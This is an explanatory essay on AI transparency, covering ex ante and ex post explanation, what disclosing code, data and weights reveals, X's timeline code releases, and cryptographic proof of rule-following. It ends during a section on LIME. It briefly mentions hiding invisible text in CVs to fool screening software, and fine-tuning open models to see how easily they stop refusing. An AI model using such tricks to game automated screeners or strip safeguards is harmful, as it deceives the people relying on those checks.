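# Transparency of AI systems before and after they act, and whether deep models can be fully transparent

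## What does it mean to make an AI system transparent before or after it acts?

An AI system is transparent to the extent that people can find out what it is for, how it works and why it produced a particular output. Transparency was the most common principle in 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, according to a count cited in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020).

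Ex ante transparency means releasing information about a system before anyone deploys it, or before it handles a given case. An ex post explanation is an account, given after an output or decision, of why the system produced it. For example, a bank practises ex ante transparency when it publishes its lending criteria, and gives an ex post explanation when it writes to a refused applicant with the reasons. Both tasks were fairly easy when people wrote the rules that computers applied, but became hard once computers began to fit the rules to data.

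### How a learned model becomes opaque

For a long time, people wrote every instruction a program followed. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, calls such hand-written systems transparent by design. A taxpayer may not know how the tax office's software calculates a rebate, but a person wrote the rules and others can read them, so the system stays opaque only if its owner wants it to.

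In machine learning, people supply examples and a computer finds a rule that fits them. The examples are the data, such as 200,000 past loans with a note of which ones the borrowers repaid. The rule starts as a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which engineers often set at random. A simple credit model may have ten weights, while a large language model has billions. A program called the training code fits the weights to the data. It runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the known answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over the whole data set until the errors stop shrinking. The formula with its final weights is the learned model, which the lender can run without the data or the training code.

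Nobody in this process writes down how the model should treat a given case. An Amazon recruitment tool that made the news in 2018 shows what can result. Walmsley recounts that the company had trained the tool on the CVs of many years' applicants and employees, most of them men, and that it marked down CVs containing words relating to women. This can happen without any programmer intending it. Larsson and Heintz observe that unfair results of this sort arise from the relation between data and algorithm, and that a review of the code is very unlikely to find them.

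Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see into systems like these. The first is deliberate secrecy. COMPAS, a program that several US states have used in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, turns the answers to 137 questions into a score for the risk that a person will reoffend, and the company that owns it treats the calculation as a trade secret. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or statistics even when a company hands them over. The third is the scale and form of the model. A model may combine thousands of inputs at once in a way that matches no pattern of human reasoning, so even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

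These reasons for opacity need different remedies. A court can end secrecy with an order, and a hired expert can make up for a claimant's lack of skill. Neither remedy helps when a model's form prevents even experts from understanding it, and that problem can remain after a firm has complied with every disclosure order. In practice the reasons overlap and people confuse them. COMPAS might be quite simple, but the public cannot tell because its owner has not disclosed the calculation. Even when a laboratory publishes all the weights of a large neural network, nobody can say in plain words what most of them do.

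### Timing and object

A dispute about European law produced a pair of distinctions that other scholars soon took up. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and many researchers and journalists reported that it would give people a "right to explanation" of decisions computers made about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disputed this in their 2017 paper *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, and to do so they had to say what such an explanation might be.

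Explanations of automated decisions differ in what they cover and when they are given. An explanation can cover how the system works in general, called system functionality, which includes its logic, purpose, expected consequences, and details such as its decision trees and criteria. Or it can cover the reasons and individual circumstances behind one specific decision, such as how much each feature counted in that person's case. An explanation given before the automated decision is ex ante, and one given after it is ex post.

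An explanation can come before or after a decision, and it can cover the system in general or the specific decision. Wachter and colleagues allow three of these four combinations. An operator can explain both the system and the specific decision after the decision is made. They write that an explanation given beforehand "can logically address only system functionality", because nobody can know the rationale for a decision that has not been made.

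Their own illustration is a credit score, and a small invented one with real arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose a lender uses this rule:

score = 2 × (income ÷ €10,000) − 3 × (missed payments); approve at 5 or more.

An applicant earns €40,000 and has missed two payments. The score is 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, and the lender refuses. With one missed payment the score would have been 8 − 3 = 5, and the lender would have approved.

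Before any decision, the lender can publish the rule and explain its consequences. Only income and payment history count. Each missed payment cancels out €15,000 of annual income, so an applicant needs €25,000 with a clean record, €40,000 with one missed payment, and €55,000 with two. After rejecting an applicant, the lender can explain the score. The applicant gained eight points for income and lost six for missed payments, which left the total three points short. One fewer missed payment or another €15,000 a year would have led to approval.

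| | How the system works in general | Why it decided this case |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the decision** | The rule, the pass mark and the consequences of a refusal | Impossible, according to Wachter and colleagues, unless the model is simple and fully disclosed |
| **After the decision** | The same information, given later | The applicant's score, the data behind it and the points for each item |

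The published rule already implied every figure in the lender's later account. An applicant who knew the rule and her own record could have worked out the refusal and the reason for it before she applied.

She could not have worked out what the lender had on file. Suppose she has missed only one payment, but a credit agency has recorded a second by mistake. Under the published rule, she would expect approval. She can infer from the refusal that something went wrong, but she can learn what it was only from an account of her own case that includes the "two missed payments". An ex post explanation can therefore add facts about the event itself: which data went in, which version of the model ran, and whether a clerk overrode the score.

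### Whether the fourth combination is impossible

Wachter and colleagues make an exception to their rule for a lender that uses a simple or linear model and discloses it fully. They accept that in this case it is possible in principle to predict the rationale of a specific decision beforehand. But a logical limit would apply to simple models as well as complicated ones, so if it doesn't apply to the credit score above, the difficulty with other models must have another cause.

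Selbst and Powles replied to Wachter and colleagues later in 2017, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They point out that most learned models are deterministic once trained, so the same input always gives the same output. The model is a function f, and anyone who has f can work out f(x) for every possible applicant x. A complete account of the system therefore lets you work out every decision it will make. Selbst and Powles add that Wachter and colleagues classify explanations by whether they come before or after the decision, but the model can be run before the decision is made. A lender can run the applicant's data and explain the result before issuing a decision.

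The same point applies to a neural network. If the lender replaced its rule with a network of a billion weights and published them all, the applicant, or a friend with a suitable computer, could enter €40,000 and two missed payments and see a refusal, then enter one missed payment and see an approval. She would know the outcome, and one change that would reverse it, before the lender had done anything. But she would not have a general rule, such as that each missed payment cancels out €15,000 of income. To get one, she would have to try many combinations and hope to find a pattern, and with just 100 yes-or-no inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible applicants, or about 10³⁰. The network would be as hard to understand after the decision as before it.

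An account of a particular case can identify which part of the function mattered there. Suppose the lender ignored missed payments for anyone earning over €50,000. The payment history would then be the reason for refusing one person and irrelevant to another, under the same published rule. Selbst and Powles therefore go a little too far when they say that there is no such thing as a case-specific decision rule, because one model decides all cases. They are right about the function, but an account of one case is still useful even though it adds nothing to the function.

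Their argument also has limits, some of which they state. It holds only if the model is deterministic. In 2017 they set randomised outputs aside as untypical, but these have since become common with chatbots, whose language models usually draw each next word at random according to a list of probabilities. Selbst and Powles had already addressed this case, arguing that once someone has explained the probabilities, there is no further reason behind the random draw. The argument also holds only while the model stays the same. If a lender retrains its model in March, its January disclosure is out of date.

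Explaining a specific decision in advance also requires knowing the input. A borrower knows her income and can look up her payment record, but nobody knows in advance the exact sequence of camera images that will precede a driverless car's collision. Even if the car's software fixes a response to every possible sequence, no one can tell before the crash which sequence will need explaining. So for systems that act in an open environment, Wachter and colleagues are right in practice about the timing, though not for a logical reason.

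Selbst and Powles concede that trade secrecy might also prevent applicants from running their own data through a model, since this would probably require disclosing the whole model. They also concede that many machine-learning systems could not be explained in either the general or the specific sense. They argue only that if an operator can explain the system, it can also explain an individual case.

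Walmsley distinguishes the explainability of a system in general from that of a single output, and uses COMPAS to show that an output can sometimes be explained without a complete account of the system. A prisoner may ask how the program weighs answers about education against answers about family, or why it gave him a score of 80 per cent. A full explanation of the weighting, together with his questionnaire, would explain his score. But someone without a complete account of the program might still be able to explain it if the prisoner had scored very high on a few key measures. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) goes further, arguing that explaining automated decisions need not depend on the public understanding how the systems work. For example, a lender can tell a refused applicant that one fewer missed payment would have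 brought approval, without disclosing its formula.

Most real disclosures reveal much less than the complete function, so it is still useful to distinguish between describing a system and explaining a particular case. For example, "We consider your income and your payment history" accurately describes the lender's rule in general terms, but no applicant could use it to predict or dispute a decision.

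### What the explanation lets a person do

Selbst and Powles propose a functional test instead of choosing among the four categories, writing that such "ironclad separations miss the point". The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On their reading, the information must be meaningful to the person it concerns, who presumably has no technical training, and must help her act, for example by contesting the decision. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to exercise her legal rights.

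They prefer this to a test based on autonomy or dignity because it is hard to say how much explanation dignity requires. They fear that such a vague interest will be outweighed when a company invokes something as concrete as a trade secret. They still accept that explanations have value in themselves, because people want some control over what happens to them.

If the lender gives only a list of features, the explanation fails the test, because the applicant learns what to check but not whether an error would have mattered. "You scored 2 and needed 5; we counted two missed payments at three points each" passes, because she can see that one entry in her record is wrong and know that correcting it would bring her to the pass mark. A statement about averages may pass for one person and fail for another. If 95 applicants in 100 have never missed a payment, income decides nearly every case, and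 "income is the most important factor" is a fair guide for most people. It would mislead the woman with two missed payments, whose income would have been high enough to pass if her record had been clean. Selbst and Powles raise the same problem about outliers and conclude that the individual is entitled to the explanation, so one that serves the typical person is not enough.

Their example of a minimum standard is harder to meet than they allow. They say the person should understand the decision well enough to judge whether she has a claim for discrimination. The lender's formula contains neither sex nor ethnicity, and an explanation of one refusal would show nothing wrong. If members of one group miss payments more often for reasons unrelated to their ability to repay, the evidence is in approval and repayment rates across thousands of applicants. Walmsley makes the general point that bias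 across a whole system shows up in statistics, while an operator can usually defend a single discriminatory decision with some plausible argument. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues found that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, African Americans were almost twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk label from COMPAS. They found this pattern without the secret formula, and an explanation of one prisoner's score would not have revealed it.

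A useful explanation can still be false. A lender could tell the applicant that she had moved house too recently. She would understand that and could act on it, but it would be false, since the formula does not use addresses. An explanation must therefore also be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) reaches a similar pair of requirements from software engineering. It defines an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal, and proposes making correctness part of the definition.

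### Three meanings of "before"

Writers on AI use "ex ante" and its near-twin "ante-hoc" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Wachter and colleagues, like many lawyers, use "before" to mean before a decision about a particular person. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) follows them and includes the possible consequences of automated decision-making for the individual among the things to provide beforehand.

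Engineers and regulators often use "before it acts" to mean before deployment. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language-processing models, recommends explaining a model before deployment where the stakes are high, to reduce the risk of failure. These explanations are for whoever decides on release, who mainly wants to know how the system performs across many cases. That review can take place years before a particular decision. A lender might show a regulator its test results in 2026 and turn down an applicant in 2028, after retraining the system several times.

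In computer science, "ante-hoc" often describes how a model is designed rather than when it is explained. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) applies the term to models that are interpretable by design, meaning that people can follow them directly, as with a short list of rules. Post-hoc methods instead explain a finished model from outside, usually by approximating it. The terminology is unsettled. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reserves "inherently interpretable" for models that need no special intervention in their design, and notes that other authors apply the phrase to every ante-hoc technique. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) classifies the contrast between built-in and post-hoc explanation as one of time, which shows how easily design and timing are conflated.

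Whether a model is interpretable by design or explained with post-hoc methods is a separate question from whether transparency comes before or after it acts. A lender's formula can be interpretable by design, but if the lender keeps it secret, there is no ex ante transparency. A hospital might provide ex ante transparency about a neural network that nobody can follow by publishing its full test results. Engineers can use post-hoc methods before deployment to look for faults in a finished model. And a lender with a readable formula still owes a refused applicant an explanation of her case after the decision.

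Nor does a readable form ensure that anyone understands the model. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, call "ante-hoc interpretability" an overloaded concept and give the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a branching series of questions. A small tree is easy to follow. A very large one is just as open to inspection and far too big to take in, though a program can extract from it the few rules that bear on a given case, and those rules will be true to the model. People misread small trees too. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which users, asked for the most important feature, tended to choose the one at the top of the tree, which is not necessarily right. (Whether a readable form costs accuracy is a separate question.)

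### What each kind is for

Information given before a system acts helps people decide whether to approve it, buy it, use it or submit to it. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, say this information supports judgements about a system's safety, fairness, efficacy and compliance with the law, and they stress that different groups need different information even for the same judgement. A regulator deciding whether to trust the lender's model would want error rates and approval rates by group. An applicant choosing between two lenders would want the pass mark. Some of the most useful disclosures don't describe the system's inner workings. Walmsley includes among these a statement of what a system can and cannot do, and notice that one is dealing with a machine, and points out that a company can provide both simply by being honest.

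Disclosing the rule in advance lets people game it. Walmsley mentions job applicants who could type "Oxford" or "Cambridge" in invisible white text on a CV to get past a screening program. This matters less when following the rule means doing what the decision-maker wants, as when an applicant learns the lender's formula and starts paying her bills on time, than when the rule rewards something easy to fake, such as a certain word on a CV.

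After a decision or an accident, an explanation can no longer help people approve or choose in that case, but they may need one to contest the result, repair the system or establish who is liable. To contest her refusal, the loan applicant needs to see the entry recording "two missed payments". To prevent a repeat, the lender's engineers need to know how the false entry got through and how many other files contain one. A court deciding who should pay needs to know whether the fault lay with the credit agency that supplied the record, the lender that chose three points per missed payment, or a clerk who mistyped a figure. The lender can answer all these questions only if it kept records when the model ran. The EU's AI Act provides for explanation both before and after a decision. It requires providers of high-risk systems to make them clear enough for the organisations that deploy them, as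 *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out, and it entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions afterwards.

The purposes overlap. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) says that disclosing the criteria and procedures behind decisions exposes bias, improves the decisions, and also helps people challenge errors. An applicant who has read the rule in advance will spot a wrong refusal sooner.

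Walmsley tentatively argues that when nobody can explain a system, the right to challenge its outputs may serve as a substitute for an explanation. People can object that a decision is wrong without knowing how it was made, and a human reviewer can look at the case afresh. That would help the applicant, provided the reviewer checks the file against her bank statements. If the reviewer reads the same false entry and applies the same rule, the applicant will be refused again, and without an explanation she will not know which document to bring.

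## What can be disclosed before deployment, and why does source code say so little about a learned model?

Before deploying a system, a developer can publish its training code, architecture (the model's structure, such as how many layers of arithmetic it has and how they connect), training data, weights, test results and documentation. Source code is the most obvious of these to request, but Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call its disclosure "at best a partial solution". Readers can learn a lot from code when people wrote the rules in it, but very little when the code fits a model to data.

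### Reading the code

Suppose a tax office's program contains the instruction "if income is below €20,000, pay a rebate of €300; otherwise pay nothing". Anyone who can read that line knows what the program will do for every taxpayer, including those who have not filed yet. An analyst can also see that the condition splits taxpayers into two groups, and can test one case from each group instead of thousands of random ones.

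Even for conventional software, reading the code has limits. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that secured much of the internet's traffic, came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could inspect. It remained there for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding such mistakes missed it. A program's behaviour can also depend on things outside its text, such as the time of day or the version of some other software on the machine. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Programmers can still prove facts about a particular program, especially one they designed with the proof in mind.

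With a learned model, the rule isn't in the text at all. Source code, as Kroll and colleagues put it, "only exposes the machine learning method used and not the data-driven decision rule". A very small program is enough to show this. It chooses an income cut-off for loans:

1. Take a list of past loans, with each borrower's income and whether the borrower repaid.
2. At every point halfway between two neighbouring incomes, consider two rules: approve everyone above it, or approve everyone below it.
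3. For each rule, count the errors, meaning the defaulters it would have approved plus the good payers it would have refused.
4. Keep the rule with the fewest errors.

Two lenders run this program on six past loans each. At Lender A, the borrowers earning €10,000, €20,000 and €30,000 defaulted, and those earning €40,000, €50,000 and €60,000 repaid. At Lender B it was the other way round, because its better-paid customers had taken out enormous loans for doubtful businesses. The program counts these errors:

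| Cut-off | €15,000 | €25,000 | €35,000 | €45,000 | €55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A, approve above | 2 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| Lender A, approve below | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Lender B, approve above | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Lender B, approve below | 2 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 |

Lender A will approve people who earn more than €35,000, and Lender B will approve people who earn less. An applicant who earns €40,000 gets a loan from Lender A and a refusal from Lender B, although the two programs have identical source code. Because the labels are reversed, a rule that makes *e* errors on one lender's six loans makes 6 − *e* on the other's, so the best rule for Lender A is the worst possible rule for Lender B.

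A careful reader can still learn something from the code. Both lenders will look only at income. Neither can end up approving only middle earners, because the program fits a single cut-off. It also counts an approved defaulter and a refused good payer as equally bad, though a default probably costs the lender far more than a lost customer does. A critic can object to that design choice without seeing any data. Training code and architecture therefore disclose the permitted inputs, the family of possible rules and the definition of an error. For a large neural network, that family is wide enough to include both excellent and terrible rules, so knowing it excludes very little.

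### Adding the data and the weights

The other kinds of disclosure fill different gaps. For Lender A they would work like this:

| Disclosure | What an outsider can predict or check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and architecture | The rule will use income alone, with one cut-off | Where the cut-off lies, and which side gets the loans |
| Training data | The lender had only six loans to learn from | The rule, until someone runs the code on the data |
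| Weights ("€35,000, above") | The decision for every possible applicant | That the rule rests on six loans |
| Test results | How often the rule was right on the loans in the test | How it decides, and how it treats other kinds of applicant |
| Documentation | What the lender means the rule to do, and for whom | Whether the statements are true |

In this example, anyone with the code and the data can rebuild the rule exactly. That is much harder for a large model. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so a second run gives a somewhat different model unless the developer recorded every random choice. A run may also cost millions of euros. Reading the billions of training examples would not let anyone predict what the model will learn from them.

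The training data are still useful to an auditor who never trains a model. The auditor may find that a group is missing, that half the labels are wrong, or that the developer included private records. Anyone who read the CVs used to train Amazon's recruitment tool could have seen that most came from men. An auditor also needs the data to check whether the training set included questions from a published test, in which case a high score may reflect memorization rather than ability.

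Open weights let outsiders run the model on their own machines, with inputs of their choice, without asking the developer or being monitored by it. The copy doesn't change, so a second team can repeat a test and should get comparable results. Researchers can also record the numbers that pass between the layers, and some use them to try to work out the model's mechanisms. They can also alter the model, for instance by training it further to see how easily it stops refusing dangerous requests. This access improves testing. Kroll and colleagues explain that testers who can see inside a program can run every test an outsider could, and can also choose the inputs most likely to cause trouble.

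Anyone can read Lender A's two weights, but a billion weights are a list of unlabeled numbers. The list also does not show whether the company's service runs the same version of the model, or what instructions and filters it uses. Still, a firm should not be able to use this difficulty to excuse total secrecy. Strandburg (2026) argues that even inscrutable algorithms allow some forms of disclosure, and the table above supports this, since four of its five rows do not depend on anyone understanding the weights.

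### What counts as open source

People have disputed what "open" means because a developer can publish some of these things and withhold others. On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), a system qualifies if its terms let anyone use, study, modify and share it. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. It can describe the training data instead of releasing it, provided a skilled person could use the description to build a "substantially equivalent system".

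Most of the argument was about the missing data. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports critics' view that a language model is not truly open source without its data, because others cannot fully reproduce it and transparency and security suffer. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* answers that data are not like software. Privacy law, copyright and other rights restrict what a developer may pass on, and they differ between countries. A developer may be legally allowed to train on a text but not to republish it. The Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* adds that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

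The two lenders show how a description of the data can fail. Suppose Lender A described its data as "income and repayment records for six past loans". A skilled person could collect Lender B's records, which fit that description, and get the opposite rule. They could tell from the published weights that something had gone wrong, but not what. Descriptions work better for large collections of web text, since two samples gathered in the same way will resemble each other far more than two sets of six loans. Even then, a description may not stay adequate. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum during the drafting, one contributor asked what would happen if a court forced a dataset's publisher to withdraw the version a model had used, leaving only a later one. The definition seems reasonable for people who want to build on a model, but someone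 who wants to know whether a particular medical record went into it needs the data, or an auditor who has seen them.

### Tests and documentation

Test results describe what a model did on the inputs tested. Suppose a lender operates in a town where everyone north of the river earns more than €35,000 and everyone south of it earns less. One model approves applicants who earn more than €35,000, and another approves those who live north of the river. The two models make the same decision for every applicant in the town, so they get identical scores on any test that uses the lender's records. Then a nurse earning €45,000 moves in south of the river, and the first model approves her while the second refuses her. More tests on the old records would not have revealed this difference, so a tester would have had to think of trying an applicant like her.

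Test results are also weaker evidence about rare failures than people tend to assume. If a model passes 1,000 test cases without an error, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, because a model that fails that often would produce a clean run about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a system that handles a million cases a year would fail 3,000 times. The calculation holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of those the model handles after deployment. Volkswagen wrote engine software to defeat emissions tests, so its cars' test results were a poor guide to what they emitted on the road.

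Kroll and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Amit Datta and colleagues found that changing the gender setting in users' advertising profiles changed which advertisements for high-paying jobs appeared. The experiment provided strong evidence about behaviour but did not identify the mechanism, so a company that wanted to correct the pattern would still have had to find its source. The experimenters also could not say whether the result would hold beyond the data they had collected.

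Developers usually report tests in written documentation. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that states what a model is for, which uses to avoid, what data it learned from, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A system card covers a whole product, including the instructions, filters and tools that surround the model. AI companies often publish system cards with new language models to report the results of tests for dangerous abilities and describe the safeguards.

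A buyer can use these documents to check whether the developer intended the model for the use the buyer has planned, and a regulator can hold the developer to what it wrote. But the same company usually chose the tests, ran them and decided which results to include, so a card is the company's own account of its model. Its value depends on whether somebody else can check it, which is easy with open weights and otherwise requires the company's cooperation.

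### The case of X

Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its "For You" timeline on 31 March 2023. The company said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The timeline is a good test of that promise because it mixes hand-written rules with learned models. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which reconstructs the 2023 system, each request gathered about 1,500 posts, around half from accounts the user followed. A learned model then estimated how likely the user was to like each post, reply to it and so on. A formula multiplied each probability by a point value and added the results, and the posts with the highest totals went to the top.

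People set the points by hand, and the values the company published in 2023 give a like 0.5 points and a reply 13.5. In an invented example, a holiday photograph has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235. An insult to the user's football team has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29 and ranks higher. If a reply earned only 5 points, the photograph would rank higher, by 0.15 to 0.12. Anyone can read this policy from the formula and argue about it, but the formula doesn't explain why the model gives the insult a 2 per cent chance of a reply from this user.

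Outsiders learned some of Twitter's ranking rules from the hand-written parts of the 2023 code. The blue checkmark had once marked accounts that Twitter had verified, but by then people could buy it with a subscription. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the code multiplied the scores of these subscribers' posts by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for people who did not. The release revealed less about the learned parts. In CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Sol Messing called it highly redacted and incomplete, but saw nothing to suggest that the published parts were inauthentic. The model's weights, the data and many of the inputs were missing.

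X made a large update in 2025, which brought its language model Grok into the labelling, filtering and ranking of posts. Bekavac and Mayer audited the result, some 615,000 lines of code. They began with the finished timeline and traced each decision backwards until they either found its source or came to something that X had not published. They sorted the components into four classes:

- **Everything is there.** A filter removes any post more than 48 hours old before scoring, and both the rule and the number are in the code.
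- **The logic is there but the live settings are not.** The code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same for replies, so a stranger's reply keeps 0.5625 of its score. X can override both numbers without changing the public code.
- **Only the request is there.** The code asks an outside service called Navi for 15 probabilities and receives them. The model itself is absent.
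- **Only a name is there.** X keeps a list of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances of appearing, with no published criteria.

They found 13 missing pieces on which the running system depended. One was the set of points. All 30 values were zero in the public code, which would give every post the same score. The boosts for subscribers were also gone, or remained only in code that no longer ran. But the system now passed an author's subscription status to the ranking model, which may raise a post's score a great deal or not at all because of it. A reader could find the number 4 in the code in 2023, but by 2025 whatever had replaced it was in unpublished weights.

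X's released code removes posts that Grok has labelled as spam, if X has the filter switched on, but nothing in the release defines spam. A label's name is weak evidence of its criteria. Bekavac and Mayer point to files from a Meta AI agent in which a "safety blocklist" of websites included the *New York Times* and the BBC. They suggest that X publish a model card for Grok with its instructions, its training objectives and its accuracy for each label, which auditors could examine even without the weights. Another Grok label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label has no effect on recommendations. The auditors found nothing in the release to contradict that, but they could not tell whether unpublished systems use the label.

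In January 2026 X released the code of a new system, built around a model like Grok. X (2026) wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", which left less to learn from reading the code. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the release contained neither the model nor any information about its training data, and X withheld the points "for security reasons". "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model," the researcher Ruggero Lazzaroni told Engadget. The lack of the model and the data information would have been enough for the release to fail the Open Source AI Definition.

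X has since added a miniature two-layer trained model, released in May, so that people could run the whole process from start to finish. In August it published the points and the code of its filters. Slashdot quoted Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, as saying that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. The August release filled some of the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer had found in the 2025 code. It also showed that X had cut the points for a reply from 13.5 to 5.

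None of these releases could have shown how the timeline affects the people who read it, which may be the most important public question about it. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, which found that switching on the "For You" timeline may move people's political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the change lasted after they switched it off. A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) suggests that the model learned to show posts that attract many reactions, and that angry right-wing posts attract more than their share. This is plausible, and if it is right, the effect could have arisen without anyone at X writing code to favour one side. To check it, researchers would need the full model or its training data.

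### How disclosures go out of date

The points that X published in 2023 changed almost at once. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the company had already updated the file after releasing it, and that platforms adjust such numbers frequently. The 2026 points have changed too. According to a log kept by one user who follows each release, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 by December, an increase of 29 per cent in about four months. The log records three other values in between, the first of them by September.

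Old code in a release can also mislead auditors. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release still contained three pipelines from 2023 that the timeline no longer used. The files referred to 36 settings that the 2025 release did not define, although X had defined all of them in its July 2023 version. Had they not checked whether the code still ran, the auditors would have reported the missing settings as gaps in the live system. They recommend that companies mark which code is in use and number their releases to match the versions in service.

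Kroll and colleagues observe that when a system retrains itself after every decision, a disclosure is obsolete as soon as the operator makes it. A disclosure can also become incomplete while the model stays the same, if the model is given new tools or a new use. Suppose a company tests a language model that can only write text, and later connects it to a web browser and a payment account. The model can now spend money, which the old tests did not cover. Or suppose a hospital takes a model whose card describes it as a tool for summarising news, and uses it to summarise patients' notes. The card is still accurate about summarising news, but it does not cover the hospital's use.

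### Proving that a rule was followed

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding a decision-maker to account. They consider it insufficient partly because code is hard to read, but also because a refused applicant who understands a lender's published rule perfectly still can't tell whether the lender used it on her. Some American election authorities, for example, have run updated, uncertified voting software in place of the certified version. Chance makes this problem worse, because an official who runs a visa lottery with open code can rerun it until the desired names come up, and the winning draw will look like any other.

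Publication also lets people game a rule, as tax cheats would if they knew which signs of fraud the authority looks for. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose a way to prove that an operator followed a rule while keeping the rule secret. It relies on the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. For a lender it would go as follows:

1. Before it takes any applications, the lender puts the file containing its rule through a standard calculation. This produces a short string of characters, the commitment, and a secret key. The lender publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from it, and the lender cannot later find a different rule and key that match.
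2. For each applicant, the lender also publishes a commitment to her data and another to its decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that anyone can check. This shows that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision, and it reveals nothing else about any of them.
4. If she sues, a court can order the lender to open the envelopes, and can check that the contents match the strings.

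For a lottery, the operator would derive every random choice from one starting number, so that anyone with the number could replay the draw. To keep anyone from controlling the result, the operator could build that number from several sources, such as a figure that each applicant supplies and another that the operator sealed in advance. The proofs can also show that a rule has some properties, for instance that an applicant's score would have been the same if her sex had been different.

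With a learned model, the lender has to seal the weights. If it sealed only the training code, it could switch from Lender A's rule to Lender B's, and the code it later revealed would still match what it had sealed. Sealing the weights again after each retraining would also date each change, which helps with disclosures that go out of date.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme has drawbacks. Engineers have to build it in from the start, and the calculations can be slow for some applications. If a lender destroyed its key, a court could only assume the worst about what was in the envelope. Most importantly, the method shows only that the lender chose the rule in advance and applied it to everyone, which they call procedural regularity. A lender could still prove that it had applied a foolish or unjust model to every applicant. The test of reversing an applicant's sex would not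 reveal that a model disadvantages women by marking down part-time work in an area where most part-time workers are women.

So "not necessary" applies only to checking whether the operator followed its own rule. Someone still has to examine the rule or its results to find out whether it treats people fairly, and even in this scheme, a court that wants to examine the rule must first order the lender to hand it over.

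## What can an explanation given after a decision show, and is it true to the model?

Engineers can use post-hoc methods to explain the decisions of a model that nobody can read. They run the finished model on many inputs and summarise how the output changes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are among the best known methods, and a model with two yes-or-no inputs is enough to show how each works.

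Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default from whether she has missed a payment in the past year (A) and whether she already has another loan (B). The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is 0.4 or more.

| Applicant | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.1 | Approve |
| Missed payment only | 0.3 | Approve |
| Other loan only | 0.2 | Approve |
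| Both | 0.8 | Refuse |

This table is the whole model, so a reader can understand it without a special method and check each explanation against it. The applicant has both a missed payment and another loan, and the lender has refused her.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply close to one case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. LIME works as follows:

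1. Describe the case in terms a person can follow, such as which words a message contains or which patches make up a picture.
2. Make many variants of it by removing some of these at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Fit a simple formula to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features. Variants close to the original count for more than distant ones.
5. Present the coefficients of that formula as the explanation.

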